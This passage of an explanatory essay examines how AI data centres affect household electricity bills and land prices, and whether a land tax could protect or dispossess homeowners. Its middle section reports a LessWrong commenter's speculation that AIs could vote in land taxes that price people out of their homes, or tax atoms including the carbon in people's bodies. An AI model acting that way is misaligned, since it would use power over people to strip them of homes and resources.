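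Estimates for household bills are smaller and disagree even about the direction.

- Researchers at MIT found that data centres had raised household electricity prices by 2.1%, using data from 2010 to 2024, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). Prices at customer-owned cooperatives did not rise.
- A study of 42 utilities put the cost at $1.70 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours, or about 4% of the price increase between 2020 and 2025, as Nordqvist reports in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (2026).
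- *Have data centers raised your electric bill* (2026), published by the electricity research institute EPRI, found that doubling data-centre capacity lowered household prices by about 4% between 2015 and 2024.

Growing demand can lower electricity prices by spreading a utility's fixed costs, such as power lines, over more sales, but only while the grid has spare capacity. Rhodium Group notes that growing demand has coincided with lower prices nationally, but that planned data centres have already raised prices in PJM, the grid that serves much of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest. Retail prices rose 2.5% faster than inflation in 2025 (Storrow, 2026, *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate*). A Columbia University review, *The effects of load growth on electricity prices in the United States*, attributes that year's rise to a mix of regional causes, not to growing demand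 alone.

Who pays also depends on regulation. Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026) reports that data centres paid 38% of the $8.25 billion in grid costs linked to their growth in 2025, and that most of the remaining $5.13 billion fell on residents. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) reports that lower-income rural households bore a disproportionate share. Divided equally among all American households, $5.13 billion would be about $39 each. Regulators could make data centres pay more of these costs, and several AI companies have promised to pay more.

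These costs are far too small to price most people out of electricity. They are also weak evidence about the distant future, because companies can build more power stations but cannot make more land.

Land prices near data centres have risen far more, but only in a few places. Developers have paid over $2 million an acre in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. In neighbouring Prince William County, they offered some rural homeowners close to $1 million an acre, compared with roughly $1,000 for the Montana pasture. Buyers in Virginia are paying for power lines, fibre-optic cables and planning permission as well as land, so these prices are a poor guide to the cost of an ordinary plot. The sales also made some homeowners rich. Such a boom hurts tenants and people who have not yet bought.

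### Taxes that price owners out

Owning a home protects against rising land prices only if the owner can afford the taxes on it. A LessWrong commenter suggested that AIs could vote for unaffordable land taxes, imagining them as followers of Henry George, the nineteenth-century economist who wanted to tax land at its full rental value. The commenter's flat could hold several hundred server racks, so the tax on it would be very high. AIs might also tax atoms, including the carbon in people's bodies.

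Suppose a retired couple own a home on a site that a data-centre company would rent for $50,000 a year. A land tax of 80% of that rent costs them $40,000 a year, whether or not they let the site. If their income is $30,000, they have to sell. A buyer who wants a 5% return would have paid $1 million for the site without the tax, but will pay only $200,000 when the tax leaves $10,000 of the yearly rent. The couple lose 80% of the site's value as soon as buyers expect the tax to last, even though they still legally own all of it.

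Here the erosion comes from a tax that treats every owner alike. The couple might still receive more than they paid, because AI demand created much of the value that the tax took. But they need somewhere else to live, and the price of other sites may have risen too.

Another participant replied that people could hold index funds or gold, whose value should grow faster than a land tax unless land became especially scarce. Kulveit and colleagues fear that land could become that scarce.

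A better reply is that the government could pay the revenue back to people. If it taxed land at 80% of its rental value and shared the money equally, someone with a plot of average value would get back what she paid. Someone with no land would receive enough to rent 80% of an average plot. The amount she received would rise with rents, so she could afford the same amount of land however small her share of total wealth became. If companies and AIs held most of the land, almost everyone would gain.

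Such a tax also has economic advantages. Trammell and Patel point out that taxing land does not reduce its supply, and that owners cannot move it abroad. The revenue cannot exceed what natural resources earn, which is about 5% of world income today, or roughly $700 a person. But if demand from AI made resources scarce, both the revenue and the need for it would grow.

The protection depends on who receives the revenue. The LessWrong commenter imagined eight billion people among eight trillion AIs. If each AI received the same payment as each person, people together would get 0.1% of the revenue. If people still held 10% of the land by value, they would pay a hundred times as much as they got back.

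Human voters have generally protected homeowners from such taxes. In 1978, after rising house prices pushed up tax bills, Californians limited increases in a home's taxable value to 2% a year until it is sold. Loudoun County taxes the equipment in its data centres and has used the revenue to cut the tax rate on homes. Payments to residents are less secure. Alaska has paid its residents a share of its oil wealth every year since 1982, but in 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for that year's payment.
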